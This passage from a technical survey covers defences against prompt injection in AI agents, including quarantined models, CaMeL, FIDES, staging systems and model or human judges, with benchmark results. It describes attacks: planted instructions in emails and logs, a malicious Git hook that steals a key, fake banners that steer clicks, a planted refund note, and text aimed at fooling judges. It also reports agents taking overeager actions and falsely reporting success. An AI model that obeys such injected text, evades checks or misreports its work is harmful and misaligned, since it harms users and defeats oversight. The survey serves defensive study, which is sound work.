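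The last row of the table is the most serious for security. Taint tracking against SQL injection can ignore most implicit flows because the program's branches are fixed, but an agent has no such branches, and the text it reads can determine which tool it calls next. *The LLMbda Calculus* warns that a tracker which ignores control flow is weakest where data can act as instructions, because an attacker can then leak a lot of information through the agent's choices. A builder can guard against this by applying the context label to the call itself as well as its arguments, or by having the model commit to a plan before it reads anything untrusted. SPA does the latter, but the agent then cannot change its plan if the log contains something unexpected.

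## Keeping suspect content away from the agent that acts

Labels restrict what an agent may do after it has read an attacker's text, but the text can still influence the agent. *Quarantine* keeps a suspect output, or the component that produced it, away from anything that can act on it. In most designs, one model reads untrusted content and another chooses the actions without seeing that content.

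### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing an assistant into two models and a controller. The privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools. The quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text, and has no tools. The controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and stores the results in variables.

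Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email:

1. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email. The controller stores the text as `$VAR1` and returns only that name.
2. The privileged model requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`.
3. The privileged model tells the controller to display `$VAR2`, and the controller shows the summary to the user.

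If the email contains an instruction to delete the inbox, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model cannot delete anything. Its summary is as suspect as the email, so the controller must never pass the summary to the privileged model. Willison allowed an exception for answers that software can check, such as a category from a fixed list.

Willison also called the proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build, and one mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model removes the protection. A malicious email can still make the quarantined model write a summary that persuades the user to paste private text into an attacker's website.

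Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes a further weakness, which researchers from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich pointed out when they introduced the CaMeL system. For example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and explains that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model correctly plans to email the document to whatever address the quarantined model finds. If an attacker has replaced Bob's address in the notes with their own, the assistant sends them the document, even though it takes only the steps the user asked for.

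### CaMeL on one request

CaMeL adds information-flow control to the two models. The privileged model writes a complete program from the user's request alone, in a restricted version of Python. For Bob's document, the program would look roughly like this:

```
notes = find_file("meeting notes")
name = ask_reader("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
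document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

Here `ask_reader` calls the quarantined model, which returns a value in a requested format, such as an email address. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. It labels each value with its sources and its permitted readers, and carries both labels over to any value the program produces from it. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, although, unlike Hardy's tokens, they describe data and do not grant access.

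Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe these policies as Python functions that examine the tool, its arguments and their labels, and return "allow" or "deny" with a reason. Suppose that outsiders can edit the notes, and that the policy for email requires a recipient address from a trusted source:

| Step | Source of the new value | Result |
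|---|---|---|
| Find the notes | The notes file (untrusted) | Allowed |
| Extract the document's name | The notes, through the quarantined model | Stored as an untrusted value |
| Extract Bob's address | The notes, through the quarantined model | Stored as an untrusted value |
| Fetch the document | The document, chosen by a name from the notes | Allowed |
| Send the email | None | Stopped, because the address came from the notes |

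The check stops the email whether the address is Bob's or the attacker's, because both would come from the same untrusted file. The software can then ask the user to approve the address. A policy that allows the email if the recipient already has permission to read the document would interrupt the user less often. It would stop the attacker's address, and would allow Bob's only if he already has access. An attacker could also change the document's name in the notes, so that Bob receives the wrong file.

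CaMeL finds the problem only on the last line, after making the earlier model calls. CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, adds a check before the program starts. It creates a simplified version of the program and examines every path through it. It can reject a program that sends a message to an address extracted by the quarantined model, and show the privileged model the failing path so that it can write a better program. It can also enforce rules about a whole run, for example that the agent must eventually close any incident ticket it opens. The simplified version allows loops to repeat any number of times, so CaMeLoT may reject some safe programs. Checks that depend on actual values, such as a document's readers, still have to wait until the program runs.

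### What CaMeL guarantees

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties. *Control-flow integrity* means that the planning model alone determines which calls can run, in what order and under what conditions. *Data-flow security* means that untrusted data cannot manipulate the arguments of those calls or the values that determine which branch runs. Separating the models guarantees control-flow integrity, so nothing in the meeting notes can add a step that deletes files. Data-flow security depends on someone writing the policies correctly.

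Most useful policies let some untrusted text through. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that instructs the quarantined model to produce an empty summary. If the policy requires only a trusted recipient, the agent will send the empty summary. CaMeL controls where text goes but cannot verify that it is true, so in the outage example, an attacker who can write to the log could cause a wrong diagnosis, and the engineers might then shut down a working component.

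Like other integrity checks, CaMeL does little about the planning model's own mistakes. But the model writes the whole program before anything runs, so a person or another check can review it in full, which is impossible when an agent decides one step at a time.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) reports that its system, CaMeL, completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with security guarantees, while an undefended agent completed 84%. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, for the median task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. The seven-point loss is small for a guarantee of this kind, though AgentDojo's tasks suit designs that plan in advance.

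The CaMeL paper, in a passage quoted by Willison, states that prompt injection is not fully solved, that users have to write and maintain the policies, and that frequent approval requests can tire them. In the Bob example, a tired user who approves the attacker's address undoes the protection. *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled*, an article by Schmidt Sciences, one of the project's funders, is less careful and states that CaMeL "fended off all known prompt injection attacks".

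### Selective hiding in FIDES

The two-model pattern hides all untrusted results from the privileged model. FIDES, whose context labels the previous section described, hides a result only when reading it would make the context label more restrictive. If an email's date is trusted and its body is not, the agent sees the date but sees a variable name in place of the body.

The agent can use that name to pass the body to a tool. Just before the call, FIDES replaces the name with the text and the text's own label. A policy can therefore require a trusted recipient but accept an untrusted message, which is impossible when everything the agent writes shares one context label.

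The agent may also open a variable, which gives the context that variable's label. This makes more tasks possible, but it means that hiding no longer gives enough protection without label checks. Costa and colleagues also tested the parts separately in their AgentDojo experiment with GPT-4o. The injection counts are their corrected ones:

| Design | Label checks | Successful injections | Average benign utility |
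|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | Off | 152 | 84% |
| Untrusted results hidden, and the agent cannot open them | Off | 0 | 47% |
| FIDES | Off | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES | On | 0 | 50% |

Strict hiding stopped every attack without any label checks, and FIDES with checks completed only slightly more tasks. The strict design's 47% completion rate is somewhat inflated, because AgentDojo counted as completed some tasks where it guessed luckily and others where it stopped without doing anything.

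### Answers too small to hold an instruction

An agent that cannot read an email may still need to know something about it. FIDES can let the quarantined model answer in a narrow type, such as yes or no, or a choice from a list. The software enforces the type by allowing the model to generate only text that fits. FIDES then adds the type to the answer's label, and orders types by how much information they can carry:

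yes/no ⊑ choice from a list ⊑ free text.

Costa and colleagues describe an agent that must read three emails and create a calendar event if one requests a meeting. The agent keeps the emails hidden, asks the quarantined model whether any of them requests a meeting, and reads the yes-or-no answer. If the answer is yes, another query stores the meeting details in a variable, which the agent passes to the calendar without reading. The policy allows the event even though the yes-or-no answer is untrusted, but would block it if the agent had read free text. An attacker can create a false meeting this way, but cannot make the agent forward the inbox.

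The AgentDojo results for FIDES do not measure this feature, because Costa and colleagues left enforced types out of those tests. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, built three agents around the same idea. Their quarantined model can pass on only numbers, yes-or-no answers and fixed choices:

| Agent | What the acting model receives | Attack in the test |
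|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Two scores from 0 to 10 for each product review | A review tells the agent not to buy the product |
| Scheduling | Suggested meeting times, chosen from fixed slots | An email asks for private details from the calendar |
| Bug fixing | The type of bug, with file and line numbers | A bug report asks for an unrelated file |

None of the attacks succeeded, but the method can withhold useful information from the model that acts. In the bug-fixing agent, the model that edits the code never reads the description of the bug. To compensate, a planning model writes three possible fixes from the file and line numbers, and a judge that has read the bug report returns only the number of the best one.

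Narrow types block instructions but not false values, and Jacob and colleagues exclude misleading data from the attacks they defend against. A fake review can still receive a high score, though the shopping agent uses the median score, which one fake review among many barely changes. An email address also has a narrow format, but in Bob's case the attacker wants to control the address itself.

The size of an answer matters as well as its type. A date within the next year carries less than nine bits, but a whole number of unlimited length could encode a paragraph. Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists to prevent such attacks, and a builder should limit the range of numbers too. If the agent reads k yes-or-no answers, an attacker who controls all of them can choose among at most 2ᵏ combinations. With three or four answers, a builder can check what the agent would do for each combination.

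### Tasks that depend on what the content says

Some tasks need more than a few small answers. Costa and colleagues call a task *data independent* if one sequence of actions completes it whatever the stored data contains. Write T(d) for the set of action sequences that complete the task when the data is d. The task is data independent if

⋂ T(d) ≠ ∅, taken over every possible d.

Passing a hidden variable to a tool counts as the same action whatever the variable contains. "Send my last three emails to Ana" is therefore data independent, but "do the tasks on my to-do list" is not, because the list determines which tools the agent needs. Costa and colleagues classify 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks as data dependent, compared with about 43% of its Slack tasks and 44% of its bank tasks.

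In the outage investigation, the next step depends on what the log shows. If the log points to a full disk, the agent should look for large files, and if it points to an expired certificate, the agent should check the certificate's date. A planning model that cannot read the log has to guess which step is needed. *Twin Agent* (2026) describes plan-first designs as less suitable for long tasks such as software engineering, where an agent has to keep checking results and changing its approach.

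One response is to accept the restriction. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper whose designs limit agents "to explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks". This suits a company whose agent does a few known jobs, such as processing refunds, but it would rule out most coding agents.

### Writing the branches in advance

A planner can also prepare for many situations in advance. Foerster and colleagues tried this with agents that operate a computer through its screen, where almost every step depends on what appears. The planning model writes a program with a branch for each situation it expects, such as a cookie banner covering a web page. While the program runs, a quarantined model looks at the screen and answers yes-or-no questions that select the branch.

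These programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo. The method kept up to 57% of the performance of an undefended agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 when a task counted as complete if any of five attempts succeeded, but only 28% on a single attempt. The choice of planning model mattered more than the choice of screen-reading model, so newer planners may well do better.

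The method used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. A version built on FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it called the planner again with the full history at every step.

Foerster and colleagues also found an attack, which they call *branch steering*, that follows the program's own branches. An attacker draws a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The program already contains a step for closing cookie banners, so the agent clicks the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site. Policies help less here than with email because a click at a point on the screen has no fixed meaning. Comparing the screen with the page's code, or asking another model to confirm the click, did not reliably stop these attacks.

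*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes limiting the websites and tools that each branch may use. An agent that clicks the fake banner then couldn't follow it to an unapproved site, though it could still take the wrong approved branch. If no trusted source can supply a security-critical value that the task needs, such as an account number, the system asks the user for it before the program starts.

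### Revising the plan without reading the reason

*Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) lets the planner change its plan after a step fails, but restricts what it learns about the failure. Like the version of CaMeL in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Kaer is for teams of agents. An agent that cannot finish its step chooses a reason, such as "information not found" or "capability not granted", from a fixed list, so the planner never reads the agent's own words. The planner can then make seven kinds of repair, such as adding a step or giving the work to another agent, and software checks the new plan against the original permissions.

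Mallick and colleagues tested Kaer on 14 tasks that require a change of plan, with one malicious agent in the team. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Kaer blocked 92.3% of attacks, compared with 69.8% for ControlValve, an earlier defence, and 35.0% for a system without defences. Without an attack, Kaer completed 64.3% of the tasks and ControlValve 54.3%, which is a small difference on so few tasks. In most of the successful attacks, an agent reported false results as a success, which Kaer accepts without checking. Adding a language model to check results raised the share of blocked attacks to 96.8%.

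For the outage agent, this would let the planner add a step when the log lacks the information it needs. It would not help the planner choose between checking the disk and checking the certificate, because none of the listed reasons describes what the log contains.

### Letting the reading agent keep some tools

Willison's quarantined model has no tools because it can't be trusted to use them safely. But some tools are harmless even if an attacker controls them, and an agent with only those tools can follow untrusted content from step to step. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) gives the agent that handles untrusted data a separate access token, which works only for a minimal set of tools and resources. Each such agent starts with a fresh context, so it has no private data to leak unless the trusted agent passes some on.

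Zhou and colleagues use labels to determine which tools an agent can still use. In their system, the main agent can start a subagent in a separate computation with its own label. The subagent begins with its usual tools and loses access to some of them as it reads untrusted data. It returns its result as a labelled value, which the main agent can pass on without reading, so the main agent's own label does not change. For example, a subagent could read several Slack channels, choosing which to open next as it goes, and draft a message. The tool that sends the message would then check the labels on the message's contents.

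Current models resisted all of AgentDojo's stock attacks in this setup even without label rules, so Zhou and colleagues simulated something worse. Whenever a subagent read an injection, they replaced its entire prompt with the attacker's text. Each of four models faced 735 such attacks on Slack tasks:

| | Without label rules | With label rules |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 16–42% | 0% |
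| User tasks completed under attack | 67–76% | 40–48% |

Like the Flowsh test, this one assumes that the attacker already controls the reading agent. The rules also blocked a good deal of legitimate work, but even with them the system completed roughly twice as many ordinary Slack tasks as CaMeL.

A similar arrangement would suit the outage investigation. The reading agent could run in a sandbox with no network connection, with access to the log and read-only diagnostic commands. It could follow the evidence from the log to the disk or the certificate and return a diagnosis as a labelled value. The log's readers label would still stop the main agent from posting that diagnosis in Slack, so someone on the operations team would have to read and approve the message.

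## Holding actions until they can be judged

The outage agent's draft has to wait while a member of the operations team reads it. Holding an action can help even when nobody is reviewing it, because the system can then take into account what the agent does next, which often shows whether the held action was harmless.

### Why a yes-or-no check decides too early

Hempel and colleagues illustrate the problem with a developer, Alice, and an attacker, Eve. Alice asks an agent to set up a code repository, and the agent reads a guide that Eve wrote. The guide includes instructions to install a pre-commit hook, a script that Git runs each time someone records a change. Many legitimate projects use such hooks to check code, but Eve's hook sends Alice's private key to Eve.

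A check that can only allow or refuse must do so when the agent writes the hook, even though a harmless hook and a harmful one may look alike until they run. Refusing protects Alice but breaks every legitimate setup that needs a hook. Codex accepts this tradeoff by keeping the `.git` folder read-only. Allowing the write leaves the hook in the repository, even if a later check catches it sending the key.

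Holding the write moves the deadline for judging an action from when the agent proposes it to when it would become irreversible. KAIROS builds on earlier research showing that a monitor able to withhold an action and insert it later can enforce more rules than one that can only let a program continue or stop it. The agent has to keep working while the action is held, or no new evidence appears. An ordinary approval prompt stops the agent until somebody answers, so it delays the action without giving the reviewer any new evidence.

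### A copy, a queue and a stand-in

*Staging* means holding an effect where the system can still discard it, and *committing* means making it real. For files, the system records the agent's changes in a separate layer on top of the real folder. The agent sees the folder with its changes applied, but everyone else sees the original. Committing merges the layer into the real folder, and aborting deletes the layer.

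The system holds outgoing messages and requests in a queue, and the agent cannot release them. If the agent expects a reply, the system can return a placeholder, such as a note that the request succeeded, and the agent continues as if it had.

GitHub uses a simple version of this for agents that run inside its automation service. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that such an agent can read from GitHub while it works, but its comments, issues and proposed code changes go into a buffer. After the agent exits, software checks that the buffered changes are of kinds the workflow's author allowed and are within a set limit, for example three proposed code changes per run. It also removes secrets and unwanted content such as web addresses. A separate job, described in GitHub's *Threat Detection*, looks for injected instructions, leaked secrets and malicious code before anything takes effect.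 These safeguards have failed at least once. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* reports that researchers got a workflow to post private repository content in a public comment.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes YoloFS, a file system for the user's own machine that stages every change until the user commits it. The agent cannot commit its own work. After each command, YoloFS shows the agent which files changed and lets it return to an earlier state. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the changes seemed to fit the task, so the agents left them, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it (99%) and interrupted the user less.

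Some effects cannot wait. KAIROS handles them as follows when its rules do not settle the matter:

| Effect | What KAIROS does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Writing or deleting a file | Applies the change to a staged copy | The agent can go on using the changed file |
| Sending a request whose reply only confirms success | Holds the request and returns a stand-in | The agent can continue without the real reply |
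| Fetching a web page | Gets a decision before sending the request | The agent needs the page |
| Answering the user | Lets the answer through | KAIROS does not cover harm done by the answer's text alone |

The prototype cannot determine what the agent needs, so it estimates this from the type of web request. It treats requests that change something on a server as able to wait, and requests that fetch something as urgent.

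### How KAIROS decides what to hold

The person who runs KAIROS writes a short policy listing trusted sources, sensitive data and the destinations that may receive it. The policy also says whether to trust the user's task. For each effect, ordinary code then works through three questions:

1. Does an explicit rule forbid the effect? If so, KAIROS refuses it.
2. Do the values that steer the effect, such as a recipient or a command, come from a trusted source?
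3. May the destination receive the data in the effect?

KAIROS releases the effect if the second and third answers are both yes, and otherwise defers the decision. Only the steering values need a trusted source, so an agent may email a summary of a stranger's message as long as the address comes from a trusted source.

KAIROS cannot follow a value through the model, so it keeps a set T of values that the agent has received from trusted sources, including the policy and, normally, the user's task. A value x counts as trusted if

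norm(x) = norm(t) for some t in T,

where norm removes spaces and differences in capitalisation. Nothing the agent writes can add to T. If the user names Bob's address in the task, an email to Bob passes this test, while an email to an address that appears only on a web page does not.

If KAIROS fails to recognise a trusted address, it only defers a harmless email, but failing to recognise sensitive data may cause a leak. KAIROS therefore searches the whole effect for any fragment of text from a sensitive source, such as part of a key inside a web address.

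A *judge*, which can be a second language model or a person, decides whether to allow each deferred effect. It receives the user's task, the policy, the history, and the untrusted content behind each effect. KAIROS describes in words where each value came from, for example that it came from a file and not from the user's message. Hempel and colleagues avoid the label "untrusted" in these descriptions because language models tend to treat it as a verdict.

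The judge can release only what the policy deferred, so it cannot override an explicit prohibition. If the judge fails or gives an unreadable answer, KAIROS blocks the effect. In information-flow control terms, the judge performs endorsement and declassification. Older papers recommend leaving these to small, checkable programs. A language model is neither small nor checkable, so KAIROS limits how many decisions reach it.

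### The planted hook, step by step

With these parts in place, Alice's case runs like this:

| Step | What KAIROS does |
|---|---|
| The agent reads Eve's guide | Records the text as untrusted |
| The agent writes the hook | Defers the decision and puts the hook in the staged copy |
| The agent records a change in Git | Lets the agent continue, so the hook runs from the staged copy |
| The hook tries to send Alice's key to Eve | Refuses the request under the policy |
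| The judge reviews the hook | Discards it, because the history now includes the attempted theft |

The real repository never contains the hook. A harmless hook would have run without incident, and the judge could have released it.

The example works only if the hook misbehaves during the task. If the hook were written to wait a month, the judge would have only its code and origin, which is roughly what a reviewer has without deferral. The policy must also include a rule against sending keys, because KAIROS refuses an effect outright only when an explicit rule forbids it.

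In practice, the decision may come well before the task ends. The prototype can keep only one group of held effects open at a time, because its staging software has a single writable layer. The need to hold another effect forces a decision on the first group, as does any attempt to send out something the agent based on a stand-in.

### KAIROS in tests

Hempel and colleagues tested KAIROS on AgentDojo, AgentDyn's open-ended tasks, and AutoDojo, where a language model rewrites each attack up to six times to get past the defence. For AgentDyn and AutoDojo, the figures without KAIROS come from the benchmarks' developers.

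| Benchmark and agent | Attack success without KAIROS | With KAIROS | Benign utility without KAIROS | With KAIROS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 2.7% | 82.7% | 85.1% |
| AgentDojo, Qwen3.6-35B | 28.3% | 1.3% | 87.0% | 84.6% |
| AgentDojo, Llama-3.3-70B | 32.3% | 2.4% | 29.8% | 32.3% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| AutoDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% | 8.8% | 66.7% | 65.3% |

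The small gains and losses in benign utility probably mean little, because Hempel and colleagues ran each configuration once. The more important result is that KAIROS prevented most attacks with almost no loss of benign utility. In the same GPT-4.1 test, CaMeL let through only 0.2% of attacks but completed just 38.0% of the ordinary tasks.

A strict version of KAIROS, which refuses everything it would otherwise defer, had the same attack success rate as the full version within the noise of a single run, but its benign utility was only 42.7%. The fixed policy therefore provided nearly all the security, and deferral with a judge recovered the other half of the useful work. In runs without attacks, the policy settled 83% of effects. The judge wrongly refused one of the remaining effects and released the others.

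A weaker judge mostly reduced how many ordinary tasks the agents completed. Hempel and colleagues paired three sizes of Qwen3.5 agent with three sizes of judge on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Replacing a 27-billion-parameter judge with a 9-billion-parameter one barely changed attack success, but two of the three agents each completed two fewer of the 16 ordinary tasks, a drop of 12.5 percentage points.

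All of these security tests used simulated tools, and an adapter turned each call into an event for KAIROS that included the tool's name and arguments. At a real boundary, KAIROS would receive only file operations and web requests, so its policy could express fewer rules and the judge would have to infer more. None of the benchmarks includes an attack made of steps that are each legitimate on their own, so Alice's hook, the case that best justifies deferral, is an untested illustration.

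Hempel and colleagues found that KAIROS added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to each web request on the real virtual machine, which is negligible next to a model's response time. The judge's calls raised token use by 17.7% without attacks and 33.6% with them.

### Cordon and the whole task

KAIROS holds an effect only when its assessment of that effect is uncertain. Cordon treats the entire task as one *transaction*, a database term for a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. It writes file changes to a staged copy and queues every outgoing action, then checks the task as a whole before releasing any of them.

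Chen and colleagues state the rule for committing a transaction T as

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D).

Here C stands for what the user currently wants, what the agent may do and what the system's policy allows. E is the set of outgoing actions, and W and D are the file writes and deletions. A commit therefore requires that the task passes the checks, that no outgoing action has already left, and that the system can still undo every file change.

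As the agent works, Cordon records which results fed into which later steps. For the outage agent, it records the path

log with a key → summary → Slack message.

One of Cordon's rules forbids any path from a secret to an unauthorised recipient. Cordon applies the rule while a message is still in the queue, so it can block the message or ask someone to approve it. An approval covers one action, one recipient and a limited time, so approving one message does not let the agent post another.

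Staging also makes some harmful commands easier to recognise. In one test case, an agent triaging a checkout problem runs a helper command that looks routine but adds data to an SSH configuration file. In another, a cleanup command deletes many files in a folder where the agent is allowed to delete files, so a sandbox would permit it. Cordon runs each command on a copy and checks the result, so a simple limit on the number of deletions is enough to stop the cleanup command.

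Chen and colleagues tested 45 risky workflows in areas such as coding, customer support and data analysis. Without protection, the harmful effect went through in all 45. They also built stand-ins for existing kinds of check, such as prompt guards, sandboxes and output filters. These stopped 14 workflows, detected five too late and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45.

This comparison favours Cordon because Chen and colleagues designed the workflows around evidence spread over several steps, which Cordon records and most of the other checks do not. They also wrote the stand-ins. The result supports the narrower claim that checks on single steps miss this kind of harm, but it does not show how often such harm occurs or how well Cordon would do on other people's workflows.

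All 45 workflows were risky, so they also can't be used to measure false alarms. On subsets of two ordinary benchmarks, agents completed about as many tasks with Cordon as without it (90.0% with and 87.5% without on τ-bench, and 100% in both cases on Terminal-Bench). Chen and colleagues do not separately measure how often Cordon misses a link between steps.

The effect on speed depends on what happens to risky actions:

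| Treatment of risky actions | Average task time | Change from no protection |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 25.55 s | |
| Approve all | 31.35 s | +22.7% |
| Approve some, reject others | 31.12 s | +21.8% |
| Reject all | 23.64 s | −7.5% |

Excluding time spent waiting for approval, tasks ran 24.6–27.9% faster under Cordon than without protection, mostly because Cordon saved model calls by ending harmful runs early. A company is therefore unlikely to see the same gain on harmless work. The figures imply that approvals took about 12 seconds per task when Cordon approved everything. A person who had to open the log and compare it with the message would probably need longer.

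Cordon works at the tool call and depends on each tool declaring what it reads and changes. It either rejects tools that cannot do this or records that they fell outside its protection. KAIROS does not need these declarations and covers any program inside its virtual machine.

Cordon also cannot make the release all-or-nothing. It can apply all the file changes together, but messages go out one at a time, and nobody can recall the first if the second fails. Cordon gives each action an identifier so that it does not send the same message twice if it crashes during release.

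### When later steps depend on a held one

Suppose the outage agent opens a support ticket and then tries to mention the ticket's number in Slack. If the system holds the ticket, it has no number yet, and a stand-in that reports success cannot supply one. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* makes dependent actions wait until GitHub has published the earlier one. If the earlier action fails, the dependent ones do not run.

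KAIROS lets the agent continue past a held effect, but agents using it complete fewer of AgentDyn's longer tasks. Under attack, they completed 37.1% of user tasks, compared with 55.5% for unprotected agents. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their utility, and those that continued past two or more kept 62%. Releasing an effect does not make its values trusted, so using the same web address five times may trigger five holds.

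After a refusal, KAIROS can discard the staged files but cannot remove the stand-in from the agent's context, so the agent may still act as if the request had succeeded. KAIROS therefore tells the agent which effects it withheld and instructs it to continue the rest of the task. This notice sometimes helps, because agents that follow an injected instruction often abandon the user's task.

The outside world can also change while an action waits. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, give the example of an agent that plans to promote a data snapshot after seeing that it passed validation. The action is no longer safe if the snapshot fails a new validation before the promotion goes through, but it is still safe if someone has only updated an audit field.

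A simple safeguard is to cancel the action if the record's version number has changed. In a test with scripted actions on a real database, this blocked 80% of the actions that were still safe after a harmless change. Checking the action's actual conditions at the moment of writing blocked none of them. Neither method allowed an unsafe write under the conditions Zheng and colleagues specified. Checking first and then writing allowed one in 45.5% of all trials, with changes timed to fall between the check and the write.

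The condition check catches only the hazards its list covers, and all five that Zheng and colleagues left off the list got past it. Version checks can fail if the agent supplies the version number, because a model sometimes writes a number it was never shown. In one set of trials, this let unsafe writes through in 4.9% of cases. The surrounding software should instead record the number when the agent reads the data.

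### Requests that need an immediate answer

Deferral does not help when the agent needs a web page to continue. The judge has to decide before the request leaves, using only the evidence available then, as an ordinary yes-or-no check does. The address itself may carry stolen data, as in EchoLeak. KAIROS can still catch a recognisable secret in the address or refer an unfamiliar destination to the judge, but it cannot wait for later evidence.

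Reading a secret, such as a password, also cannot be undone. When a command tries to read from a sensitive folder, YoloFS therefore pauses it and asks the user, naming the file, instead of staging the read. Fetching pages and packages before the agent starts reduces the number of urgent decisions.

### A judge that reads the attacker's text

To decide whether a deferred effect is legitimate, KAIROS's judge has to read the content that led to it, and an attacker may have written that content to influence the judge. The 8.8% of AutoDojo attacks that succeeded against KAIROS exploited this on tasks where the user tells the agent to follow a document. The judge mistook the attacker's instructions in the document for the user's wishes. AutoDojo's attacker learns only whether each attempt worked, so 8.8% is a lower bound, and someone who knew the judge's model and prompt could probably do better.

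Anthropic made the opposite choice for the automatic judge in Claude Code, which decides on each action before it runs. The judge sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not tool results or the agent's explanations. Text on a hostile web page therefore cannot reach the judge directly, and the agent's explanations cannot persuade it to approve an action. Anthropic also found that including the omitted text made the judge worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because the agent's account of events influenced it.

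The judge is not shown where the values in an action came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the judge cannot determine whether the agent found it in a list or made it up. In Anthropic's March 2026 tests, the judge blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real overeager ones. It usually identified the danger in the actions it missed but wrongly classified them as having the user's consent. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, does not clearly authorise overwriting the repository's history.

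Some attacks are hard to recognise without seeing the planted text. *Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that processes refunds. A note planted in a tool's reply claims that an earlier refund never reached the customer. The agent checks the order, amount and payee against genuine records, finds that they match, and several steps later refunds $3,612.59 again. The final call looks like the legitimate refunds before it.

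Liu and colleagues built a judge that reads the history of messages, tool calls and results. It splits a pending action into parts, such as the amount of a payment and the decision to make it, and identifies the source of each part. Ordinary code then checks that the passages the judge cites exist. On 479 attacked runs of Claude Code and Codex, paired with harmless versions, the judge blocked 86% of the steps that advanced an attack and 6–8% of the other actions. The best earlier method, using the same underlying model, blocked 44–47% of the attack steps and 16–33% of the other actions.

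This is a large improvement, but Liu and colleagues exclude attacks on the judge. Their judge has to read the planted note to trace the refund to it, so an attacker could write a note aimed at both the agent and the judge. A 6–8% rate of false blocks would also interrupt a long task several times.

Builders cannot fully avoid this choice, but they can limit what a deceived judge can release. KAIROS's explicit rules do this, though Hempel and colleagues included none in their tests because they did not want to block known attacks by design. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) puts fixed rules ahead of a model judge and counts attacks on the judge among the threats. The system blocked 98.9% of 280 harmful calls that Fokou wrote and sent straight to the checking software, as if an attacker already controlled the agent. Builders can also give the judge only narrow values from untrusted content, such as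 numbers and dates, but this would remove the details that show the refund note was planted.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a newer version of its judge that does not approve commands that send code or secrets to outside parties. The user has to run such a command personally or leave automatic mode. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked this judge with synthetic cases. After Anthropic strengthened the judge, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate prompt-injection test, none of the attacks on three Claude models succeeded with the judge switched on. This is weak evidence of the judge's effect, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the company's latest models without it.

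### People who approve without reading

A human judge is harder to fool with a hidden instruction than an automated one, but gets tired more easily. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, although they reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them. Most requests are presumably harmless, so the high approval rate alone isn't proof that users are careless.

A controlled study by Anthropic is better evidence. In the study, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task in which one permission request per session was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automatic judge blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have cared less about the damage, but that does not easily explain why the refusal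 rate fell during a session.

Many approval requests also give people too little information to judge them. Of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected for YoloFS, 31 involved an approval request that did not make the action's effect clear. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` doesn't show what the script will do. Staging makes the request easier to judge, because the command has already run on a copy and the reviewer can see which files it changed.

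The approval has to cover the exact action. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a user who approves the agent's next use of an email tool. An injected instruction then makes the agent email private data, and the approval covers that email too. If the user approves the exact reply instead, the injected email goes through only if it is identical to the one the user read. A queue makes this easy because the finished message is already there to read.

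*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. It recommends that approval requests show whether the user could recover from the action. For the outage message, the reviewer would then see that the text came from a log containing a key, and that nobody can take the key back once it is in Slack.

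## Checking what one agent passes to another

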